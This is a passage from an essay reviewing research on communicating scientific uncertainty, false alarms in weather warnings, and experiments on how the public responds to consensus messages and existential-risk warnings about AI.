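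Admitting uncertainty damages public trust much less than open disagreement among experts does. In 2020 Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice reviewed experiments on science communication and distinguished four kinds of uncertainty: gaps in what scientists know, ranges and probabilities around an estimate, the general point that science is never final, and disagreement among experts. Reports of disagreement usually reduced trust or belief, while ranges and probabilities usually had no effect or a positive one. Results for the other two kinds were mixed. In the same year Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues found that giving a numerical range around a statistic reduced trust only slightly, including in a test on the BBC News website.

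This supports the climate panel's practice of stating its uncertainty in agreed phrases. Experts who think the sea will rise by between 0.6 and 1 metre can say so together, and readers will probably respond better to that than to a debate between one expert who says 0.6 and another who says 1. But when experts' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe run from zero to 99%, a joint statement of that range only reports their disagreement more calmly. Hiding a real division among experts to protect trust would be dishonest, and would probably damage trust more if it came out later.

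### After a false alarm

Scientists who warn early risk being wrong, and many fear that people will then ignore their next warning. Most of the research on whether false alarms have this effect concerns the weather. In the United States, about three out of four tornado warnings are not followed by a tornado in the area warned. In a 2009 study, Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared places with different recent false-alarm rates. Where the rate was one standard deviation higher, the expected number of deaths from a tornado was 12 to 29% higher. Places differ in many other ways, but Simmons and Sutter allowed for several of them, so the result is hard to dismiss.

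Research on hurricane evacuations is more reassuring. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter questioned coastal residents who had faced evacuation orders for two hurricanes in the summer of 1996. A needless order for the first storm had little influence on how they responded to the second. People may forgive forecasters for a false alarm if they watched the storm turn away at the last moment.

In a 2015 laboratory experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, participants played the manager of a town's roads and decided each night whether to pay for salt, using computer advice that was sometimes wrong. When the advice gave many false alarms, they followed it less and made worse decisions. Making it somewhat less prone to false alarms than usual did not help much. Telling participants the probability of frost helped more, and a forecast of "a 30% chance of frost" is not deceptive if the night stays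 mild.

Warnings about technology are harder to check than weather warnings. Everyone knows by morning whether the roads froze, and the same forecaster will issue another warning within days, but nobody can say so quickly whether a warning about nuclear winter or superintelligence was false. Even with tornadoes, Joseph Trainor and colleagues found in a survey that a county's actual false alarm rate did not predict what residents believed it to be. For a slower and vaguer danger, a reputation for false alarms probably depends even more on what commentators say.

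### Experiments with messages about AI

AI researchers have not agreed on anything about AI risk that could be used like the 97% message on climate change. The nearest equivalent is that about 70% of those surveyed want society to give AI safety research a higher priority. If 88% was too low to add anything on climate, 70% is unlikely to have much effect, although people who know nothing about the subject may learn more from it.

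Consensus messages about AI's benefits seem to follow the gateway pattern. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two experiments in which messages raised perceived agreement, which made people's beliefs more favourable and made them more hopeful. Those changes in turn raised their support for AI research and their willingness to tell others about it. Favourable beliefs played a larger part when people thought scientists worked badly together, and hope did when they thought scientists worked well together. These effects were indirect, like the ones in the climate model. They are also a poor guide to how people would respond to warnings that AI may kill them, because the messages tested here promoted something pleasant.

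Critics of extinction warnings predict that talk of a distant catastrophe distracts people from the harm AI is doing now. *Nature* made this complaint in a 2023 editorial, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the prediction in three online experiments with 10,800 people. All the participants were in the United States except for half of the second sample, which was British. They read five news items about existential risk, five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or five about benefits, while a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in a uniform style so that only the content would differ.

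Items about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which rose slightly in the first experiment and stayed higher than concern about catastrophe in every group. The only sign that the items distracted people from immediate harms came in the second experiment, where those who read them rated the impact of such harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the large number of hypotheses, this difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051), and it did not recur in the third and largest experiment.

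This is good evidence against the idea that a frightening headline displaces a reader's other worries. But the critics were also concerned about money, legislation and newspaper space. A survey respondent can give both dangers a high score, but a legislature with little time for AI has to choose between them. Hoes was suitably careful when she said in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

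Longer arguments may move people more than headlines. In March 2026 Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He then spent 35 minutes in conversation with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised objections, before taking questions from the audience. About 180 people came, and 89 answered the same questions before and after the event. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares report that the average estimate of the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 35 people who changed their answer, 29 raised it.

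The least informed people changed their estimates most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it, and this group's confidence also rose most. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts were better able to weigh the objections, though they admit that two people are very little evidence.

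The survey has no control group, and one of its two authors was the speaker. Outside events can hardly explain a change within about an hour, but listeners who have just heard a case for alarm may feel that a higher number is expected of them, even in an anonymous poll. Nobody asked them again a month later. An equally fluent sceptic might have moved the audience as far the other way. Comparing Soares's talk with a sceptic's would show whether people were responding to his arguments or to hearing one confident speaker. By contrast, Severin Field's short text on AI risk barely changed the views of AI researchers, who already had opinions.

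Some campaigners have concluded that they should talk about extinction less. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to care about dangers unlike any they have known. They had 1,063 Americans compare 18 messages on six themes, four at a time, and pick the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, then those about children. Those about existential risk came last overall, and last or next to last in most groups.

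The ranking is useful for choosing between slogans, but it measures less than Trippenbach and colleagues claim. Participants picked the messages they found compelling, and nobody checked whether they later did anything, such as sign a petition. The method also gives only relative scores, so the message that came last might still persuade people who saw it alone, as the existential headlines did in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments. In the focus groups, people who cared about their jobs rarely saw politics as the answer, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Trippenbach and colleagues also have to explain why *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, moved so many viewers. They say the Second World War was still within living memory, which is less convincing for American viewers, most of whom had seen bombed cities only in pictures.

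Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger about jobs and children will create demand for rules that also reduce the risk of catastrophe. This strategy can fail, as the campaign against nuclear fallout did when it lost most of its force after testing moved underground. A law that keeps chatbots away from children might satisfy parents in the same way, but it would not change how companies train their most powerful models.

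Apart from the Czech vaccine trial, nearly all the experiments with consensus messages and AI warnings measured opinion within minutes or hours. Most of the consensus trials also used claims that scientists had long since settled, so the researchers could tell participants the right answer. People who followed the news about AI in the autumn of 2026 heard one disputed claim after another for months. To learn how that affects people's view of the risk, researchers would have to question the same people repeatedly over many months and record what each had read.
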